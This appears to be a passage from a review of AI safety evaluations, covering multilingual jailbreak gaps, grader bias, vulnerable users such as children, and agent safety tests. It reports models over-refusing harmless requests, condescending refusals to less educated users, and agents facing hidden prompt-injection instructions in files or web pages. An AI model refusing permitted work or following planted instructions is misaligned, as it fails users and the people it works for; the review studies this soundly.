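The highest τ is for a prompt about stealing a car, in Swahili. The same prompt also has very high values in Bengali, Thai, Javanese and Korean. A language's average would hardly show this, because one prompt out of 315 can't change it by more than about 0.3 points. Breaking the results down by language and kind of harm wouldn't help much either, because together those two factors explain only 8.2 percent of the variation in τ.

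High values are more common for concrete subjects such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44 percent of the prompts outside the reference group of 40 were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17 to 27 percent. Developers could use these prompts to find mistranslations or decide what to add to a model's safety training.

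The method predicts less accurately for an untested language. The researchers measured how often it gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When they withheld a random fifth of the data, the formula scored 0.939 with τ and 0.887 without it. When they withheld a whole language, it scored 0.875 with or without τ.

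The score of 0.875 is much better than guessing and better than the 0.701 obtained from each model's overall safety alone. Prompts that are hard in nine languages tend to be hard in the tenth. But τ does not improve these predictions, because estimating it for a language requires responses in that language. An evaluator without Swahili results could predict which prompts are generally risky, but not which are unusually risky in Swahili. The score measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so it gives little information about how often the model would fail.

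### Models that do worse in English

The 22 configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages come from far fewer models. They are all 16 configurations of four Grok models from xAI, all four configurations of one DeepSeek model, and two Claude configurations. When Koyejo and colleagues counted each model once, English was the worst language for six of the 16 models.

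The pattern was strongest for Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. To check whether Grok had misunderstood the Bengali prompts, Koyejo and colleagues used another model to look for signs of confusion in Grok's responses. It found them in only 2.2 percent of cases, and excluding those changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers don't know what causes the pattern, but it also appeared in a second set of prompts.

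*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared responses to plain harmful requests in ten languages. English was the safest language for the open models, as expected, but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

The choice of models explains a good part of the disagreement between studies. The best recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had no gap between languages in *AIR-BENCH Live*. The 12 models without perfect scores scored an average of 0.03 lower when the benchmark added three languages to English. English makes up a quarter of that larger set, so the average drop in the other three languages was about 0.04.

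Speech models follow a similar pattern. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight of them in five languages. The rate of unsafe responses was 5.1 percent in English and 10.0 percent in the other languages, mostly because of open models. One of these, Voxtral, reached 28 percent in Spanish and French, which are not low-resource languages.

Even similar models can give opposite results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared open models in 59 languages. The Olmo model's rate of harmful responses on one set of prompts rose from 0 percent in English to 13.7 percent in translation, while a Llama model failed most often in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from the same source, HarmBench. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. The two studies used different exact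 prompts and translations, and perhaps different versions of Llama, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Nearly all these experiments use openly harmful requests, and some add tricks to get around the safeguards. They are stress tests, and the size of the gap between languages depends on how hard the tester tries to get a harmful response. In the joint test, it also depended on the kind of harm. None of the experiments measures how often ordinary Swahili speakers get a harmful response.

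### When the model doesn't understand

Results for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, which about 42 million people speak, vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the model complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests, based on an automatic grader's scores for English translations of the responses. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers graded the same model's Yoruba responses and found only 11 percent harmful.

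The two studies used different prompts, but comprehension probably explains much of the difference. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B showed understanding of only 8 percent of the Yoruba prompts and refused none of them. Sometimes it only repeated the prompt. An automatic grader would make the model look extremely dangerous if it counted every response without a refusal as compliance, and fairly safe if it counted every response without harmful content as safe. Both results would be misleading, because the model mostly failed to respond to the request at all.

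Anyanwu and colleagues tested six models on 400 prompts, which they translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of the responses for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses to 13 percent of English prompts and 1 percent of Yoruba prompts. The lower Yoruba rate is weak evidence of safety because the model's responses showed comprehension of only 8 percent of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 99 percent of the English ones. In Nigerian Pidgin, where comprehension was 87 percent, the rate of harmful responses was 28 percent.

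Other models did understand Yoruba, with very different results. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92 percent of the prompts and gave harmful responses to 6 percent. GPT-4o mini refused 47 percent of the prompts in English but only 1 percent in Yoruba. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 18 to 41 percent, which looks like a real failure of its safeguards.

The comprehension scores also have problems. The graders marked GPT-4o mini as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused nearly all of the prompts in the other half, so the graders may have mistaken short refusals for a lack of understanding.

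*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by counting unclear responses separately. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, tested four small open models on 100 pairs of harmful prompts in English and Somali. He also gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts to see whether they could handle ordinary requests in the language.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | On-topic responses to harmless Somali prompts |
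|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% | 0% |

Every model's refusal rate was 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English. But Aya complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali, and Qwen complied with the same number in both languages. The 30 responses that Dahir's judge model classified as compliance were often unusable. Only nine were coherent passages mostly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the model that was best at Somali.

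A model that is bad at a language may therefore become more dangerous as it improves, if its safety training doesn't keep up. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a paper from Cohere Labs, raises the same concern about a multilingual model. A test that classed every response as safe or unsafe would have scored the model as 96 percent safe, but it refused only 66 percent of the requests. The other responses counted as safe were confused. If the model understood those requests better, it could refuse them or give harmful help, and the researchers can't predict which.

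### Translation errors

A translation that garbles the request can make a model look either safer or less safe. In Koyejo and colleagues' data, the Bengali version of the car theft prompt seemed to be about warming up a car. Only 43 percent of the responses to it were safe, probably because the model did not recognize the prompt as a request for help with a crime.

Native speakers checked 945 of the MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so about 11 percent had defects, even though human translators did the work. These defects explain some of the most extreme results, but translation quality accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in τ.

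The original MultiJail experiment suggests that translation quality has little effect on the average rate of unsafe responses. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), machine-translated prompts produced unsafe responses 11.15 percent of the time, compared with 10.19 percent for human translations. But the averages could be similar even if translation errors made unsafe responses more likely for some prompts and less likely for others, and machine translation may work worse for languages outside that test.

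### Tests written for local use

A well-translated prompt can still be a poor test. In Koyejo and colleagues' study, native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme results and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some mentioned the FBI or US Social Security numbers, which may not suggest the same danger to a reader in Thailand or Bangladesh.

Whether a request is harmful can also depend on local law. One copyright prompt in the joint test concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese responses, pointed out that the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so the request wasn't harmful there.

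Adapting prompts to local conditions can raise or lower the failure rate. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports results for four leading open models given localized prompts, with details for eight languages. Localization made harmful responses more common for Apertus-8B in all eight languages, but less common in most languages for the other three models.

UbuntuGuard, an African-language benchmark, uses policies grounded in African settings instead of a translated list of American harms. It tests whether models apply a stated policy, not whether they resist an attacker. Anyanwu and colleagues report that one model's F1 score fell from 36.94 out of 100 in English to 1.41 in the African-language test. The F1 score combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Models with broader training did better than models built specifically for safety.

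The score of 1.41 means the model was practically useless for this task, but 36.94 is also poor, so the problem isn't limited to African languages. UbuntuGuard also relies partly on translation, as its weak Hausa versions show.

Locally written tests make it harder to compare languages because the requests are no longer the same. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote harmful prompts in the West African languages Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90 percent of the English prompts but only 35 to 55 percent of the others. But the English prompts were blunt, while the local ones used framings such as folklore or historical drama, so the difference could come from the framing, the language or both. To separate the two effects, Faruna would also have to test English translations of the local prompts.

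Each language also had only 14 prompts. If a model refuses five of them, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent.

### Graders that work better in some languages

Faruna's software recognized refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could have counted a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. A response that isn't a refusal can also be harmless. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 55 percent of Yoruba prompts, yet native speakers found only 6 percent of its responses harmful.

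Judge models are more flexible than a list of phrases, but their accuracy also depends on the language. In the joint test, the judge model disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap of 10 to 15 percent between English and the other languages. The disagreements most often arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information and the judge accepted the response as safe.

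The effect on a comparison between languages is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the true rate of harmful responses, *s* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. The test will then report a rate of

$$s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose that 15 percent of a model's responses are harmful in both English and Telugu, and that the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses in each language. If the judge catches 95 percent of the harmful responses in English but only 70 percent in Telugu, it will flag about 16 percent of all responses in English and 12 percent in Telugu. The model will seem safer in Telugu although it is equally safe in both. An evaluator can correct for this by having people grade a sample of responses in each language, estimating how often the judge catches harmful responses and how often it flags harmless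 ones, and using those two rates to calculate the true share of harmful responses.

Translating the responses into English before grading doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which examines models that can open web pages, compared a judge model's labels for the same responses with and without translation. The label changed for 45 of 163 responses to requests in Igbo. Thirty-one went from safe to harmful and 14 went the other way, so the share labeled harmful rose from 46.6 to 57.1 percent.

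Comparing several judge models can reveal which grades are uncertain. Koyejo and colleagues compared three, which agreed most often in Korean and least often in Javanese. Switching the judge from GPT-5.2 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised GPT-4o mini's overall measured rate of unsafe responses from 6.6 to 9.7 percent. But judge models can all miss the same harms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study of 28 languages that found models had trouble recognizing harm that depends on context, such as subtle expressions of prejudice.

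### Refusing harmless requests

A model can do well on harmful prompts by refusing a lot, and the extra refusals may affect some languages more than others. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. One of the models refused unsafe requests about equally often in all 12 languages, so a test made up only of harmful requests would have found no important difference between languages. But the same model refused 6.4 percent of safe requests in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages.

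The problem was larger for Aya-23-8B in Somali. It refused 34 percent of Dahir's harmless prompts but only 5 percent of the harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, GPT-OSS-20B refused 32 to 45 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Safety doesn't require refusing this many harmless requests, because Qwen3.5-27B refused fewer of them and still had a low rate of harmful responses on one of the two sets of prompts.

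Some tests reward unnecessary refusals. When Koyejo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 review the 315 English MultiJail prompts, it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer is scored as safe, even though its refusal would leave someone asking in Swahili without help protecting their money. Evaluators can catch this by including clearly harmless requests in each language and reporting how often the model refuses them.

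## Experiments that vary who the user is

Two people can send a model the same request in the same language and need different responses. To study this, researchers keep the request the same and change the information the model has about the person, such as age, education or health. In other experiments, they also keep the response the same and change the information the grader has about the person, or who the grader is.

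Whether a model should answer different users differently depends on the question. If someone asks which gas a plant absorbs, the correct answer is the same for everyone, so a model that gets it wrong more often for some people is treating them worse. But a good response to a question about how to lose weight may depend heavily on whether the person asking has had an eating disorder.

### Factual questions from different people

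*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. The models answered the questions with and without a short biography of the user placed before them. The biographies varied the user's education, country of origin and command of English.

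On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated people and for non-native speakers. The drop was smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's was not statistically significant. Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.61 percent when it was given no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 percent of those to less educated users and in under 1 percent of those to highly educated users.

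These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that the user biographies, most of which a language model wrote, may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots with a memory feature store facts about their users between conversations, so a model may have something like a biography even when the user doesn't type one.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the method to people's apparent expertise, reading level and credulity. They first removed questions that might not have a single correct answer, so that they wouldn't mistake reasonable personalization for error. They found that irrelevant details about the person can still change whether the model's answer is correct.

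How a user writes can affect a model's response even when the prompt includes no biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English with different weaknesses, such as poor vocabulary or organization, then tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the resulting prompts. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did mirror weak vocabulary and organization. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from the worst to the best level on one aspect would add only about 0.1 to 0.4 points, though someone with limited English may be weak in several aspects at once. The experiment did not measure whether the responses were safe.

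### One response, three users

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that safety depends on the user. The researchers used Reddit posts to write general questions about health and money, with no personal details. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as illness, debt and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. A judge model then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for users with particular profiles.

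The same responses scored about 5 on the scale ("safe") for a generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. This happened with all three models, in both health and finance.

One question asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response recommended eating less, exercising at home and regularly tracking body weight. It ended by advising anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional. One profile described a 17-year-old who had only recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The instructions could trigger a relapse in her, and she would see the warning only after reading them.

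The table covers this question for three users. The scores are GPT-5's averages on health advice for each level of vulnerability. The first two users and all the shares are invented.

| User | Safety score | Share of people asking |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult who sees a doctor regularly | 5.36 | 80% |
| Adult with diabetes and little money | 4.54 | 15% |
| 17-year-old recovering from anorexia | 3.03 | 5% |
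| Weighted average | 5.12 | 100% |

The average counts as safe and is almost the same as the 5.08 GPT-5 received for a generic user. Even if the response were dangerous enough to score 1 for the teenager, the average would only fall to 5.02.

The size of the gap is uncertain. When the judge has a user's profile, its instructions allow it to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources. The instructions for a generic user contain no such rule, and this difference could account for as much as half of the two-point gap. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the scores against experts' judgments, and they describe the study as exploratory. In the weight-loss example, though, the danger to someone recovering from anorexia is easy to see whatever the exact scores.

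People may tell the model about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues tested adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, which still left a gap of about one point. People's choice of what to mention doesn't seem to be the problem. For health questions, the five facts that regular chatbot users said they were most likely to share were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most important. But what people type may differ from what they said in a survey.

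### Children and teenagers

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and gave them to 13 models in three versions. The first version gave no sign that the user was a child. The second hinted at it in the wording, for example by mentioning a friend's drawing at school. The third stated the age range in the model's standing instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose by 0.89 points with the hint and by another 0.78 with the stated age.

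The judge graded every response as if a child would read it, so some responses that scored low in the first version would probably have been fine for an adult. The most common fault, in 88 percent of those responses, was a poor fit with the child's stage of development. Other faults were more serious. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 responses to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child, and about a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible.

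Some tests count only refusals, which can be misleading. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) studied more than 26,000 prompts that students and teachers had sent to school chatbots, then wrote 299 questions that a chatbot for children shouldn't answer. They tested six models with four sets of instructions. GPT-4o mini refused 4.3 percent of the questions when its instructions described it only as a teaching assistant for children. It refused 97.0 percent when it was told to help 12-year-olds with math and not to answer anything irrelevant.

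Khoo and colleagues then added a reminder to keep responses safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old. Refusals fell for all six models, to 89.3 percent for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that the models had been refusing largely because the requests were off the topic of math, rather than because they recognized danger to a child. A refusal can also be a poor response, for example to the student in the chat logs who asked whether they were a mistake, as their mother had said. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a scale from 0 to 5 that distinguishes a vague refusal from one that explains the danger. Its 200 prompts cover ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, but they come from collections built for testing models with adults in mind.

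Even on a test about children, a model's average score can hide how it treats children as users. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts in 12 categories. A child is the user in only four categories, while the others concern people who want to exploit children. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 percent for GPT-5.4. But Fable 5 failed on 26 percent of the prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist, and on 17 percent of those about emotional dependency.

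A single prompt also can't show what happens when a teenager rejects the model's first suggestion. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a conversation at the point where the chatbot offered help or set a limit, then continuing each copy with a different reply from the teenager. The teenager might accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Clinicians wrote the 106 starting scenarios, and a language model played the teenager. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

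Without added instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the safety criteria that applied. The rate fell to 24.9 percent with instructions that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and explained how to respond to a teenager. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed it in any version of the scenario, so the typical conversation went better than these figures suggest. The instructions helped most with emotional dependence, where failures dropped from 54 to 15 percent. They did not help with indirect signs of suicide risk, where the failure rate was 52 percent with or without them. Because the instructions combined the user's age with advice on how to respond, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

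Without the added instructions, pushback raised the failure rate by about 12 points both for diagnosing mental health conditions and for help with substance misuse. A more persistent teenager could therefore get a less safe response than another teenager with the same problem.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that some of the chatbots produced before replying. The failure rate was 66 percent when this text didn't mention the risk, 58 percent when it mentioned the risk but lacked a complete plan of the necessary steps, and 14 percent when the plan was complete. The cases with a complete plan may have been easier, but the small difference between 66 and 58 percent suggests that awareness of the risk is not enough.

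### Dialect and moderation systems

Moderation systems, which decide whether to flag or remove messages, can flag harmless speech or miss abuse. Much of the research on dialect concerns African American English. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that tweets in this dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The bias therefore came partly from annotators who didn't know how to read the tweets, and models trained on their labels learned it.

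The same paper tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. Some test sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as one quoting an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or profanity. The table gives results for a simple keyword list and for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a language model built for moderation.

| Language | Keyword list: harmless flagged | Keyword list: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed |
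|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The keyword list matched none of the Hindi words, so it flagged nothing and offered Hindi speakers no protection. Counting only false alarms would make them look like the best-treated group. Qwen3Guard was much better than its smaller version at telling hateful from harmless sentences in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger model. These models are meant to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so a test on hate speech may understate how well they do that.

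Some groups will look worse than others by chance, so comparing many of them takes a lot of data. If the error rate is 20 percent for one group and 10 percent for the rest, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### When graders disagree

A safety score also depends on who the raters are. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. The raters came from two locales, five main ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the dataset treats differences between raters as diversity, not bias. Most datasets keep only a majority vote or an average, so no one can tell later whether one group objected.

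Suppose 100 people rate a response, and 20 of them belong to a group that the response concerns. If 90 percent of that group and 10 percent of everyone else consider it unsafe, 26 people object, so a majority vote labels it safe. A second response with 26 objections spread evenly across all raters would have the same average, even though nearly everyone in the group objected to the first.

People in the same group also disagree with each other. When a second parent regraded responses for CAREBench, the two parents agreed 78 percent of the time. When parents compared two responses to the same prompt, they picked opposite winners in 17.5 percent of cases. These raters were all chosen for the same reason, so some of their disagreement probably reflects unclear instructions or borderline responses. In the French part of the moderation test, native speakers considered 55 percent of the sentences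 officially labeled harmless to be hateful, so a system that disagrees with those labels may be judging the sentences as many French speakers would.

Reporting results by group preserves these differences, but doesn't settle whose judgment should count. In later work, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. Giving every opinion equal weight would build those beliefs into the score. An evaluator could instead give more weight to the people a response is likely to affect. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues do this by asking graders to judge from the perspective of the population at risk.

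### When the model doesn't know who is asking

One objection to these tests is that a model often can't know who the user is. Arif and colleagues noticed that many of the questions they collected contained no sign that a child was asking. It seems unfair to blame a model for giving a 17-year-old the same weight-loss advice as an adult when it couldn't tell them apart.

To guess someone's age or health, a model has to draw conclusions about private matters that the person may not want to share, and those conclusions can be wrong. Short messages with spelling mistakes could come from a child, someone still learning English, or a professor typing on a bus. Adjusting to a person's apparent background may also lead a model to give condescending refusals like those Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

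But a grader can use a profile even when the product has no access to one. The profiles in these experiments are invented, so nobody loses any privacy. A developer can use the results to find general responses that would be dangerous for some of the people likely to receive them, then change those responses for everyone. In the weight-loss example, the model could put the warning about eating disorders first, or ask about them before giving any instructions. This would help the teenager without trying to guess her age, though it would slightly inconvenience everyone else. Too many such questions would make the model annoying to use, so an evaluator should also measure how often it asks them needlessly.

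Sometimes the organization offering the product knows who its users are. A school, for example, can state in the model's instructions that its users are 12 years old. Evaluators can test the model with and without this information to see whether it helps and which risks remain.

### How realistic simulated users are

Most of these experiments use invented people, and real people may behave differently. Four clinicians helped Mock and colleagues choose the model that played the teenagers. They rated its conversations "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked the conversations, and clinicians may know less about what distressed teenagers type to a chatbot in private than about how they talk in an office.

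Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy here than absolute rates. If the simulated teenagers are unusually open about their problems, both the 43.3 and the 24.9 percent may be wrong for real teenagers, but the added instructions probably still help. This inference holds only if the unusual openness affects both conditions about equally. None of these tests measures how often real children or other vulnerable people receive unsafe responses.

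Researchers can make simulations more realistic by starting from real conversations, as Khoo and colleagues did with the school logs. Kempermann and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their conversations, though they acknowledge that donors may not be representative.

Realism is even harder to achieve across languages. The clinicians who worked with Mock and colleagues all practice in the United States and would probably struggle to judge whether a simulated teenager in Tanzania was realistic. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and the models scored lowest in Urdu. But they translated only the version with no sign that a child was asking, because hints that sound like a child in English might not in another language.

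## Coverage of fields of work and of agents

The most detailed count of tests by field of work covers agent benchmarks, which mainly measure what agents can do rather than how safely they do it.

### Agent benchmarks and the US labor market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in all, to the work people do in the United States. They arranged the occupations in the O*NET catalog as a tree. Each path in the tree runs from a broad field to a specific task, for example from business and finance to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. GPT-5 then read benchmark tasks and chose the paths that each one belonged to. Coverage is the share of paths that at least one task reaches:

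$$c(\mathcal{E}, T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|P(T)|}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of benchmark tasks, $T$ is the tree, $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of different paths that GPT-5 chose, and $P(T)$ is the set of all paths.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5 percent of the tree of fields and 85.4 percent of a second tree, which sorts work by skill. Coverage of skills was higher because a single task in one field can use several skills.

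The 56.5 percent figure is generous. The tree has 23 job families at its top level, and every published percentage for fields is a multiple of 1/23, so the researchers seem to have counted families, which would mean the benchmarks reach 13 of the 23. Some of the other ten are presumably manual fields such as construction. A family counts as covered once a single task reaches it. The nine tasks counted for the Remote Labor Index therefore cover five families, more than the three covered by the 2,294 programming tasks in SWE-bench, but nine tasks are too few to show how well an agent works in five fields.

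The tasks are also very unevenly spread. They are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6 percent of US employment. Three other fields get little attention even though most of their work is digital:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
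| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this focus on programming to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to describe in words, and a program can check the results. It is much harder to write a test of whether an agent managed a project well.

Whether computing gets too much attention depends on the comparison. Wan and colleagues, citing the same research, put computing and mathematics at 39.7 percent of benchmark effort and 3.5 percent of US jobs. Depending on which employment figure is right, the field is overrepresented by a factor of about 5 or 11. But 39.7 percent is close to its share of recorded Claude use, which was 35 percent on Claude.ai and 46 percent through the API. The current mix might therefore work fairly well for estimating how often today's agents fail, but not for deciding whether a law firm should start using them.

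Three benchmarks contain two thirds of the 72,342 tasks, and many tasks within a large benchmark are nearly alike. The researchers therefore drew small batches from each benchmark until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90 percent of the time on a sample of 90. The smallest shares are rough estimates. The legal share, for example, is only about 60 of 19,179 mapped examples, so a few dozen mistakes would change it a lot, though it would still be small.

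### Economic benchmarks and recorded use

Wan and colleagues could test 143 work activities with real requests from public conversations. These are only 6.9 percent of all the activities in O*NET, but they account for 31.3 percent of the Claude use that could be matched to an activity, or 27.4 percent of all Claude use. The set lacks the two most common activities in the Claude data, improving existing software and tutoring students who need extra help, though it includes similar ones.

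To cover the remaining activities, the researchers had a language model play workers in each occupation and write requests they might send. This gave them material for all 2,087 activities at an estimated cost of less than $1,000. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks written by professionals, covers 44 occupations, and the researchers estimate that it cost more than $500,000. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better, partly because they require tools and several steps.

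Invented requests are useful only if they give similar results to real ones. On 20 activities where both were available, ten models ranked in a fairly similar order on the two kinds of request, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order). When only invented requests were used, the rankings on those 20 activities were also close to the rankings on 20 activities without enough real requests, with a correlation of 0.86. This is some evidence that the best model in well-tested fields will also be the best in untested ones. But two models can keep their order while both do much worse there, and these scores measure the quality of responses, not their safety.

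### Health, law and finance

In some fields, a capability test is nearly a safety test. If an agent checks a patient's prescriptions and misses a dangerous interaction, the patient may be hurt even though nobody made a harmful request.

Tests of this kind are hard to build because hospitals and banks use private systems in which a mistake could do real damage. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a language model simulate the software. It tested 15 models on 382 tasks from ten industries, including emergency triage, screening for drug interactions and reviewing transactions for money laundering. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed.

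| Model | All tasks | Healthcare | Commerce | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 76 | 67 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 76 | 53 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 81 | 81 | 69 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus had the lowest overall score of the four but the highest in healthcare, so a hospital that chose by overall score would have picked a different model. However, the healthcare percentages for all 15 models are consistent with there being 21 tasks, in which case Qwen's lead over GPT-5.2 would be one task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62 percent would be 13 out of 21, which is compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 79 percent.

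A completion rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and asks a nurse for help from one that approves a dangerous prescription. Hu and colleagues mention another set, Claw-Eval, that scores both safety and completion on 300 tasks in nine categories. Kempermann and colleagues directly graded the safety of health and finance advice in chat, but only for single responses. Law is covered even less. It is not a separate category among the ten industries, and the roughly 60 legal examples in the map of agent benchmarks come mainly from capability tests.

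### The institutes' joint test of agents

No one seems to have mapped agent safety benchmarks by field, as has been done for capability benchmarks. The public bodies that ran the earlier joint chat test, from eight countries and the European Commission, found few public agent safety benchmarks to use when they tested agents together.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from seven public sets and added ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote. Some of the public tasks came from chat tests, so the testers changed requests like "how can I do this" to "do this for me" and supplied the tools needed.

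Each language had 156 tasks and 132 tools. Across nine languages that makes 1,404 tasks and 1,188 tools, though UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the totals as about 1,500 and 1,200. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in three kinds of situation:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
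- The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains hidden instructions to send money or private data to someone else. The agent should ignore them.
- The request is harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. For example, one of the tweets that the user wants posted contains a password.

The institutes tested two models without naming them. The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average, with rates from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. The smaller one passed 23 percent on average, with rates from 14 to 35 percent. Together, the two models passed about 40 percent of tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages, but only the larger model did better in English.

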